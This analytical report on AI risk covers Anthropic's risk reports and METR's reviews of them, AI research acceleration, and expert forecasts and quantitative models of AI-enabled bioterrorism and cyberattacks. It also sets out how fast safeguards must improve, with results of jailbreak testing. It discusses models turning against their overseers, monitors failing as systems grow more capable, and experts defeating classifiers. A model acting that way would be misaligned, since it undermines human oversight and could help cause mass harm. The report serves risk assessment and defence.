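This rating, like the one for known weapons, describes residual risk. Anthropic's August report bases it on separate arguments about whether models have strong hidden capabilities, whether they are misaligned, and whether the company's precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The two grades also have no numbers attached, so they don't show how much the risk rose. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that both capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

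METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October 2026. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

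That reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable. Suppose people give a model 100 million long tasks a year and it turns against its overseers in one task in a million, or 100 times a year. If the model is so limited that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000. If a more capable model with the same tendency has a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, the yearly chance is nearly 10%.

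To bring the yearly chance back to 1 in 10,000, the stronger model would have to turn against its overseers a thousand times less often, in one task in a billion. No existing test could confirm a rate that low. Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in 300 simulated runs, but its true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A rough estimate of this tendency is good enough while capability is low, but once capability is high, the risk depends almost entirely on a rate that testers can't measure precisely.

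METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' AI research skills are getting harder to measure as they improve, so the limits of those skills are also becoming harder to establish.

### The feedback concern

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones. If better models speed up that research, the next generation arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months.

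Suppose the next improvement of a given size takes 12 months, and each improvement shortens the wait for the following one by a fifth. Five improvements then take about 40 months instead of 60, and the last takes less than five months.

Bottlenecks could prevent this, so the concern depends more on which parts of research models can't speed up than on how much of the work they can do. If models did 80% of the research instantly but people still had to do the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be only five times as fast. Experiments that need scarce computing power or a long time to run could also limit the speedup.

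In August 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating the company's research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. CB-1 and CB-2, by contrast, depend on what a model can help someone do with a weapon.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

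Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models.

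*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, then without AI assistance it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

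Outsiders can't fully check the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material.

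Other measures of acceleration can be much higher. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI Builds Itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's estimate is more relevant to hazard because it tracks how good the resulting models are, though mostly on tasks with clear answers.

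The data are also relevant to whether progress jumped once or sped up permanently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out that explanation. A single jump would bring future hazards forward by a fixed amount of time, while a lasting increase in pace would bring them forward by a growing amount compared with the old trend.

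### The dispute over the threshold

METR had previously criticised Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated research. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR agreed, but only because later evidence showed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

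METR objected to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Its more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. A developer that watches only for full automation could miss years' worth of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

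METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR again agreed with the main conclusion, which this time was that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. However, it thought the report understated the acceleration and that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A few days after METR published this review in November, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observed acceleration from current models. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic already appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

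METR's range of uncertainty is consistent with both positions, since it includes a 1.3-fold increase in pace, which would hardly count as dramatic, and a threefold increase, which would. The practical difference is small because the threshold applies either way. A rule that counts expected acceleration also has the advantage of giving a warning before the acceleration is complete.

### Two ways for hazard to rise

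Faster research shortens the time until more capable models exist, which leaves less time to improve safeguards, though it does not make a model of a given capability more dangerous. Hazard from misaligned behaviour can therefore rise both because models become more capable and because new models replace old ones faster.

The combined effect depends on whether alignment keeps pace with capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of capability quadruples the damage a misaligned model could do, as on a steep hazard curve. Suppose also that capability used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year. The last two columns show how much hazard grows in a year.

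| How the tendency to cause harm changes | Hazard growth at the old pace | Hazard growth at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Halves every year | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| Halves with every doubling of capability | 2-fold | 4-fold |

In the second row, alignment research continues at its old speed while capability research accelerates. In the third row, AI speeds up both equally. METR's estimate covers capability on well-specified tasks. There is no comparable estimate for alignment, and researchers can't yet tell how much of the improvement in newer models' alignment is real.

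The same hazard could also rise suddenly. METR's reason for considering the risk low implies that models still lack the skill to carry out the most harmful actions. If a new model gained that skill and kept a misaligned tendency that earlier tests were too small to detect, the hazard would jump even if the model behaved the same on those tests.

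## Expert forecasts and numerical risk models

Placing an AI model on a hazard curve requires a number, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a given level of capability, rather than a rating such as "low". A few researchers have tried to estimate this number. Some ask experts for the probability directly, while others split the route to harm into factors, estimate each one and multiply the estimates.

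### The 2025 survey on epidemics

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey of this kind. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios about what AI could do, such as reaching a certain test result in early 2026.

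| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row are protection against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures would remove about 90% of the risk that the capability adds, but would leave the original 0.3%.

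The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% does not cleanly measure how much more dangerous the stronger AI would be. The experts attached slightly more risk to AI matching virologists on written questions than to AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus, which is a much greater achievement. Some may have reasoned that if AI passed the test so early, it would be far more capable by 2028. The 1.5% would then include the danger from two more years of fast progress.

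Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, more than five years early. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a 1.5% risk for 2028. But when the institute surveyed a different group some months later, the median was again 0.3%, even though the question covered slightly more kinds of disaster. The two groups may have held different views, or people may change their forecasts less when a capability arrives than they said they would while it was still hypothetical.

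### A second survey around the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They first predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, so chance could explain the differences between them.

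The participants also estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 participants answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but the participants had by then also seen one another's forecasts, so some of this convergence may come from following the group.

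Parry and colleagues then asked people how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer AI had a different result. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These estimates lie close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of novices who succeed. The 0.2% would represent dangers that do not depend on novices, such as laboratory accidents. The rest of the risk rises roughly in proportion to novices' success, so this part of the hazard curve is smooth.

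Even if risk rises smoothly with novices' success rate, it could still rise steeply or in steps as AI becomes more capable. The forecasters' answers imply that risk would more than quadruple if one generation of AI raised that rate from 5% to 50%. The forecasters did not expect such a jump. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Those rates give risks of about 0.34% and 0.42% on the straight line.

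### Multiplying attackers, attempts and success

A single probability does not show how the forecaster arrived at it. A risk model makes the steps explicit, usually in a form like this:

expected harm per year = able people × share who try each year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose one million people have the basic means to attempt an attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.01 a year, or one per century. If better AI raises the chance of success to 5%, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The same AI might also give more people the means to attempt an attack.

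| Change | Able people | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1% | 0.01 |
| Better odds | 1 million | 5% | 0.05 |
| More able people | 5 million | 1% | 0.05 |
| Both | 5 million | 5% | 0.25 |

Either change alone makes success five times as frequent, and both together make it 25 times as frequent. If measured capability also rose fivefold, the elasticity of success frequency with respect to capability would be 1 for each change alone and 2 for both, so two gradual increases would combine into a steep one. If each success kills a million people, the two changes together raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 250,000 a year.

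The multiplication can overstate the rise, because newcomers are probably less skilled than the people who were already able. If the four million newcomers succeed only 1% of the time, the total is 0.09 a year, a ninefold rise instead of a 25-fold one. The multiplication can also understate the rise, since people may be more inclined to try something they expect to work.

### A model of lone attackers

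Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI applies this approach in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His risk model covers groups of up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, who try to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He compares the present with a future in which AI passes two thresholds. For the first, AI must enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates in a trial to make influenza virus within three months. For the second, a panel of judges must rate attack plans written with AI's help as satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards, so they are close to a measure of hazard in the sense used here.

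| Central estimate | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, with future AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Able people who try each year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
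| Able people who try each year, with future AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

After adjusting for people who would fail outside a proper laboratory, Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. If one in five attacks grows into an epidemic, as Righetti assumes, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. This sevenfold rise is smaller than the elevenfold rise in the number of able people because most of those newly able belong to groups that rarely want to attempt an attack.

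Multiplying the central estimates together attributes roughly three quarters of the baseline risk to biology PhDs, although there are few of them. With the future AI, they account for about a fifth of the risk, and science and engineering graduates account for about 60%. The result therefore depends heavily on how many graduates AI could train. The 2025 laboratory trial, which used related tasks, found no gain in completing all the core tasks.

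The estimated risk also depends on how many people are willing to try, and there is very little evidence on that. Righetti doubles the share of able graduates and others who try, on the grounds that AI would make success look more likely. Without that doubling, the yearly chance in the AI scenario would be about 40% lower. His simulations show a stronger interaction between ability and willingness. Median deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their willingness, to one in a million. Raising both brings median deaths above 100,000 a year, more than twice what adding the two separate effects would give.

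Differences in how long would-be attackers persist could make hazard rise more abruptly as AI improves. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. In the survey answers he uses, most of the graduates' current chance of success comes from the few who would keep going for at least a year. AI that helps only these people adds little hazard, but hazard could rise quickly once AI shortens the work to between three and six months, because many more ordinary novices could then finish before giving up.

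The published median death toll across the simulations rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Hazard is an average, however, and rare, very deadly outcomes pull the average above the median. The 90% range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. If the results are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the averages are about four times the medians, or some 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year, which is still about a sevenfold increase. In a further scenario, where AI also helps to find dangerous new viruses, the median reaches 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

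Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap, and uncertainty grew with each step towards harm, from a factor of about 10 for the number of able people to about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for deaths.

The sixfold and sevenfold rises and the fivefold rise in the 2025 survey share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Righetti drew on the institute's survey for several factors, and the institute chose the five superforecasters from that survey's participants. The reviewers had also read a draft containing his numbers before they gave theirs.

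### From hacking scores to expected losses

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built similar models for cyberattacks and linked them to test scores. In an early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts considered how AI that could solve certain tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, would affect an attacker's chance of creating working malware. The chance without AI was 25%. The experts expected the AI available at the time to raise it slightly, and AI that could solve all of Cybench to help meaningfully. A 25% chance can at most quadruple, so any larger rise in losses must come from more attackers, more attacks or more damage per attack.

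*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adds those factors and covers nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption. Estimators consider one task at a time from Cybench or a second test, BountyBench. They assume that attackers have AI that can solve the task, then estimate how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A computer then combines random draws from these estimates into a range of yearly losses.

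In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 raised expected losses above the level without AI. AI that could reliably do every task in both tests raised them significantly further. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios. In such a model, raising each of four factors by only 20% roughly doubles expected losses.

The estimates are weakest for the most capable AI. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate various experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but they usually predicted smaller increases in the number of attacks and the damage. As the test tasks got harder, this gap widened and the human experts disagreed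 more among themselves. If the human experts are right, most of the nine curves are too flat where AI is most capable.

SaferAI checked its simulated experts with four tests, listed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. These include whether estimated uplift increases with the difficulty of Cybench tasks and whether the estimates respond sensibly to a stronger attacker or defender. The tests can show that the estimates are consistent, but none compares them with real losses. Because an increase in uplift with task difficulty is partly a condition for trusting the method, it cannot also count as a finding. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

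### How gaps in testing delay the alarm

A risk model that takes test scores as its input will be wrong if the tests miss what AI can do. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculate how late testers would notice that AI had crossed a danger threshold. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, where it rises by 1 with each step of progress. The tests at each level have sensitivity *r*, and the testers' estimate is the highest level any test has detected. The model allows no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

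If sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a crossing when danger is *d* above the threshold is e^(−*rd*). With the threshold at 5, sensitive tests reveal the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 steps on average, and they miss the crossing entirely less than 10% of the time, because there are many chances to detect it as danger climbs from 5 to 10.

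Results are much worse if tests are less sensitive at the highest levels. Bova and colleagues model this by letting sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker tests, whose sensitivity below that level is about 0.5, then miss the crossing with probability e^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or about 40%. The stronger tests miss it about 10% of the time. If the threshold lies above the well-tested range, both sets of tests miss it more than 80% of the time, so good testing at lower levels doesn't help. Testing heavily only above level 6 instead adds about one step to the delay and leaves testers with little idea of how close the threshold is.

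These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern resembles current testing in hacking and biology, where few tests are hard enough to measure the strongest models. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for much greater dangers.

The effect of a testing delay depends on the shape of the hazard curve. Suppose testers are 1.5 steps late. If hazard grows by 10% per step, it is about 15% higher than they think. If it quadruples with every step, it is eight times as high. If it jumps fiftyfold at the threshold, they miss the entire jump until the delay ends. Gaps in testing are therefore most dangerous when hazard rises steeply or suddenly, which is also when early warning is most valuable.

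### Whether such numbers are worth having

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described studies of AI and biological risk as nascent, often speculative and limited in method. Researchers have since run larger surveys and a proper laboratory trial, but the numerical estimates still come from small groups. Nine experts produced the estimates for one cyber scenario, and 11 people reviewed the model of lone attackers. Analysts can also reach vastly different conclusions from similar models, as Righetti notes Bunn and Mueller did when studying nuclear terrorism.

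There are also no past AI-enabled epidemics to check the forecasts against. Cyber estimates are easier to check, because SaferAI could base its starting values on real cases, and a badly wrong prediction of rising losses might become obvious within a few years.

Some of the forecasters' other predictions have already proved wrong, in opposite directions. The 2025 participants expected AI to take far longer than it did to match virologists on a test, which suggests that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than forecasters think. The later group expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did, which suggests that a given test score adds less danger than forecasters think. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much, so a forecast of risk in a particular year could be too high or too low.

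The way the questions were asked may also explain some of the increase in estimated risk. Someone who has just answered 0.3% and then hears about more capable AI will give a higher number, but may reach it by adjusting the first answer instead of making a new estimate. Researchers could test for this by giving separate groups one scenario each and comparing their answers. Righetti acknowledges a related trade-off in his review, since participants who saw his reasoning were better informed but also more likely to be swayed by it.

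The best argument for explicit numbers is that developers and governments decide how much protection is enough anyway, and each decision implies an estimate of the danger. An unstated estimate has the same weaknesses as a stated one and is harder to correct. Righetti publishes his figure for willingness, so a terrorism specialist who thinks it is ten times too high can replace it in the online version of his model and see how much the result changes. Results from a new laboratory trial could likewise replace his assumption about graduates without changing the other factors, but nobody can say how far the same results should move a rating of "low".

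This defence is stronger for comparisons between scenarios than for estimates of absolute risk. The yearly chance in the model of lone attackers could be ten times higher or lower than the central estimate, but some of that uncertainty, such as how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, affects the baseline and the AI scenario equally and cancels out of their ratio. The relative increase in risk is therefore better supported than the estimate for either scenario, although it still depends on guesses about how many more people AI would make able and willing to attempt an attack.

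## How fast safeguards must improve to keep risk flat

A developer that only wants to keep risk from rising needs to know by what factor the hazard has grown, not the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

### The condition for flat risk

The *safeguard failure rate* is the share of dangerous attempts that safeguards do not stop. Multiplying it by hazard gives residual risk:

residual risk = hazard × safeguard failure rate

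If hazard triples, residual risk stays flat only if the safeguards' failure rate falls to a third of its old value. More generally, if capability grows by a factor of G in a year and the elasticity of hazard with respect to capability is e, hazard grows by a factor of Gᵉ. The failure rate must then fall to 1/Gᵉ of its starting value over the same year.

One measure of hacking capability is the length of task a model can complete. AISI's faster estimate is that this length doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a G of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. Its earlier estimate was eight months, which gives a G of about 2.8. The table shows how much of the original failure rate can remain after a year if risk is to stay flat.

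| Capability doubles every | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 8 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |

At the faster pace, the failure rate must halve about every nine months if e is 0.5, every five months if e is 1, and every ten weeks if e is 2.

These elasticities are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real one. Better evidence about elasticity would be more useful than a more precise doubling time, because the requirement depends far more on e. Raising e from 0.5 to 2 makes the requirement 14 times as strict at the faster pace. With e at 1, moving from the slower pace to the faster one makes it only twice as strict.

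Biology has no comparable measure of task length, but the condition still applies wherever someone can estimate the growth in hazard directly. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, a future AI that passes two capability thresholds raises the yearly chance of an epidemic sevenfold. To cancel that rise, the safeguards' failure rate would have to fall to about 14% of its old value by the time such an AI arrives, whether that takes one year or five.

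The required improvements look small when expressed as the share of attempts blocked. At the faster pace and an elasticity of 1, a safeguard that stops 90% of dangerous attempts today must stop 98.3% in a year and 99.95% in three years. Higher block rates are also harder to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard's failure rate is below 10% takes about 30 independent attacks, all blocked, while showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000.

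The condition may also understate how much safeguards must improve, because unchanged safeguards can become less effective as the model behind them improves. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences do not improve too, for instance because a weaker monitoring model can no longer follow everything the system does.

### Preparing for a jump

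When hazard rises in steps, its average yearly growth is a poor guide to how fast safeguards must improve. If one release raises hazard tenfold, the failure rate must already be a tenth of its old value on the day of release to keep risk flat. A developer that starts only then, and halves the failure rate every 4.7 months, would need almost 16 months to catch up. Residual risk would average about four times its old level during that time, adding nearly four years' worth of the old risk.

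Preparing early is unlikely to waste effort if hazard is rising anyway. At the faster pace and an elasticity of 1, hazard grows tenfold within 16 months even without a jump, so the developer would soon need the stronger safeguards.

Developers cannot easily tell how much capability growth to prepare for. An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a safety margin covering a sixfold scale-up of its models. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. The company considered the danger minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that it might need quantitative predictions later. It would need them if capabilities rose in steps.

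Without a forecast, a developer can block far more than seems necessary at release and relax the block later. This protects against a jump of unknown size, but it also stops some legitimate use.

### Use that no safeguard covers

Filters cannot stop someone who runs a copy of a model on their own computers. Let u be the share of hazard that comes through routes without safeguards, and f the failure rate everywhere else:

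residual risk = hazard × (u + (1 − u) × f)

Even if f falls to zero, residual risk cannot fall below hazard × u. If u is 2% and f starts at 20%, 21.6% of the hazard gets through at first. Hazard doubles every 4.7 months.

| Time | Hazard | Share that can get through if risk stays flat | Required failure rate on covered use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 21.6% | 20% |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
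| 16 months | 10.6 | 2.0% | Almost 0 |
| 24 months | 34 | 0.6% | Impossible |

After two years, residual risk would be more than three times its original level even with perfect safeguards on all covered use.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are an obvious route around safeguards. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor use, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

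The estimate is based on two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

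Safeguards on closed models can remove only part of the risk when open-weight models lag just a few months behind. Suppose every attacker blocked by a closed model's safeguards switches to the best open-weight model. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months leaves that attacker with 36% to 55% of the frontier's capability. If harm is proportional to capability (an elasticity of 1), the attacker can do 36% to 55% as much harm, so even perfect safeguards on closed models would remove only about half to two thirds of the risk. If harm grows with the square of capability (an elasticity of 2), the attacker can do 13% to 31% as much harm. If the lag stays constant, the remaining risk grows as fast as hazard at the frontier.

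Cost could further raise the minimum improvement in safeguards needed to keep risk flat. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2, the open model, cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

However, the lag may have grown since. AISI compared the open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the large jumps in hacking ability that April. It cautions that open models may not repeat those jumps. The Decoder reports that a later British and American government test put Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, ahead of GLM-5.2 at exploit work but far behind the leading American models. K3's safeguards did not block any of that work.

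Safeguards on the strongest models still give defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same capabilities freely, an interval the institute's trends report calls an "adaptation buffer". An organisation that can repair its systems within four months benefits from this buffer, but one that takes a year may not. Reducing the risk that remains despite these safeguards requires protection that works whichever model the attacker uses, such as software patches and screening of DNA orders.

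A stolen model would have no lag. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, explains that Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. These protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new attack techniques, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. The company also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other routes to its models' abilities.

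Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic still applied only ASL-3 security when it had a stronger internal model, whose theft would be extremely bad. The condition for flat risk supports this objection, because if security stays the same while hazard grows, the residual risk from theft grows at least as fast.

Distillation, which means training another model on a closed model's answers, can also give that model similar abilities without the original safeguards. According to the security commentary, Anthropic's countermeasures clearly reduced how much a distilled model gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed.

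### How much stronger safeguards have become

The largest measured improvement is in biology. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of the earlier system and more than seven hours to defeat those of the later one, about 40 times as long.

If failure rates had fallen by the same factor, safeguards would be well ahead. At the faster pace, keeping risk flat for six months requires a 2.4-fold improvement if e is 1 and a 5.9-fold one if e is 2. But the hours experts need to defeat a safeguard do not translate directly into a failure rate. A seven-hour task would put off a casual user, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer, but seven hours is a small part of a weapons project that lasts months. The experts also eventually defeated both systems, as they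 had every other system they tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Progress on safeguards also depends on the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says it took about five hours to defeat biological safeguards and 10 minutes to defeat those against other harmful content. Cyber safeguards may since have caught up somewhat with biological ones. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts took six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026. OpenAI then made several changes, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

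More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. Hazard can therefore grow as a by-product of ordinary progress, while the failure rate falls only if developers keep working on safeguards.

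Anthropic has published results for several versions of its classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous content. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Measure | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, without and with the first classifiers | 86% | 4.4% | 20-fold |
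| Attacks missed by an earlier system and by the May 2025 release candidate | 6.9% | 1.7% | 4-fold |
| Successful attacks, before and after retraining on earlier attacks | 11% | 0.53% | 21-fold |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% | 8-fold |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% | 24-fold |

The fourfold improvement is the most useful for judging whether risk stayed flat, because Anthropic tested two successive systems on the same attacks. If the improvement took a year, it was enough to keep risk flat at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, it was enough only at the slower pace of capability growth. However, the attacks came from people trying to beat an early version, so the newer system might do worse against people who adapt to it.

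Human attackers can adapt to safeguards during a test, but tests with them do not show a clear trend. In an early study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic later held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four completed all eight. Each of the four spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

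In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers have since found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result, but it does not prove that the new system is harder to beat, because the first classifiers had survived even longer before the public challenge. Anthropic's own testing may also miss many jailbreaks, since Mowshowitz reads the company's August report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new ones than its other channels are.

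Even a successful attack may produce less detailed answers than an unprotected model would. In the public challenge, passing answers contained, on average, about 70% of the detail in an unprotected model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so they might have extracted more detail with further effort.

The overall failure rate also depends on how often a working attack is available. In May 2025, Anthropic expected effective and publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It did not set a target for the failure rate because it did not think it was feasible to quantify catastrophic risk with confidence.

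Anthropic's expectation allows a rough calculation. Suppose a weapons project needs 30 days of help from a model. The project takes five months if help is available one day in five, and ten months if it is available one day in ten. Interpolating between Righetti's estimates of how long would-be attackers persist suggests that about 20% would still be working after five months and 10% after ten, so the failure rate would be between 10% and 20%. Keeping risk flat for a year, at an elasticity of 1 and the faster pace, would require limiting the availability of jailbreaks to about one day in 30 to 60. No published measurement shows whether Anthropic has achieved this.

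### Eleven months without the filters

Classifier tests measure how well the filters work when they are running. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run its blocking biological classifiers on conversations in its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the records of what the classifiers flagged, so nobody would have noticed a problem from the logs.

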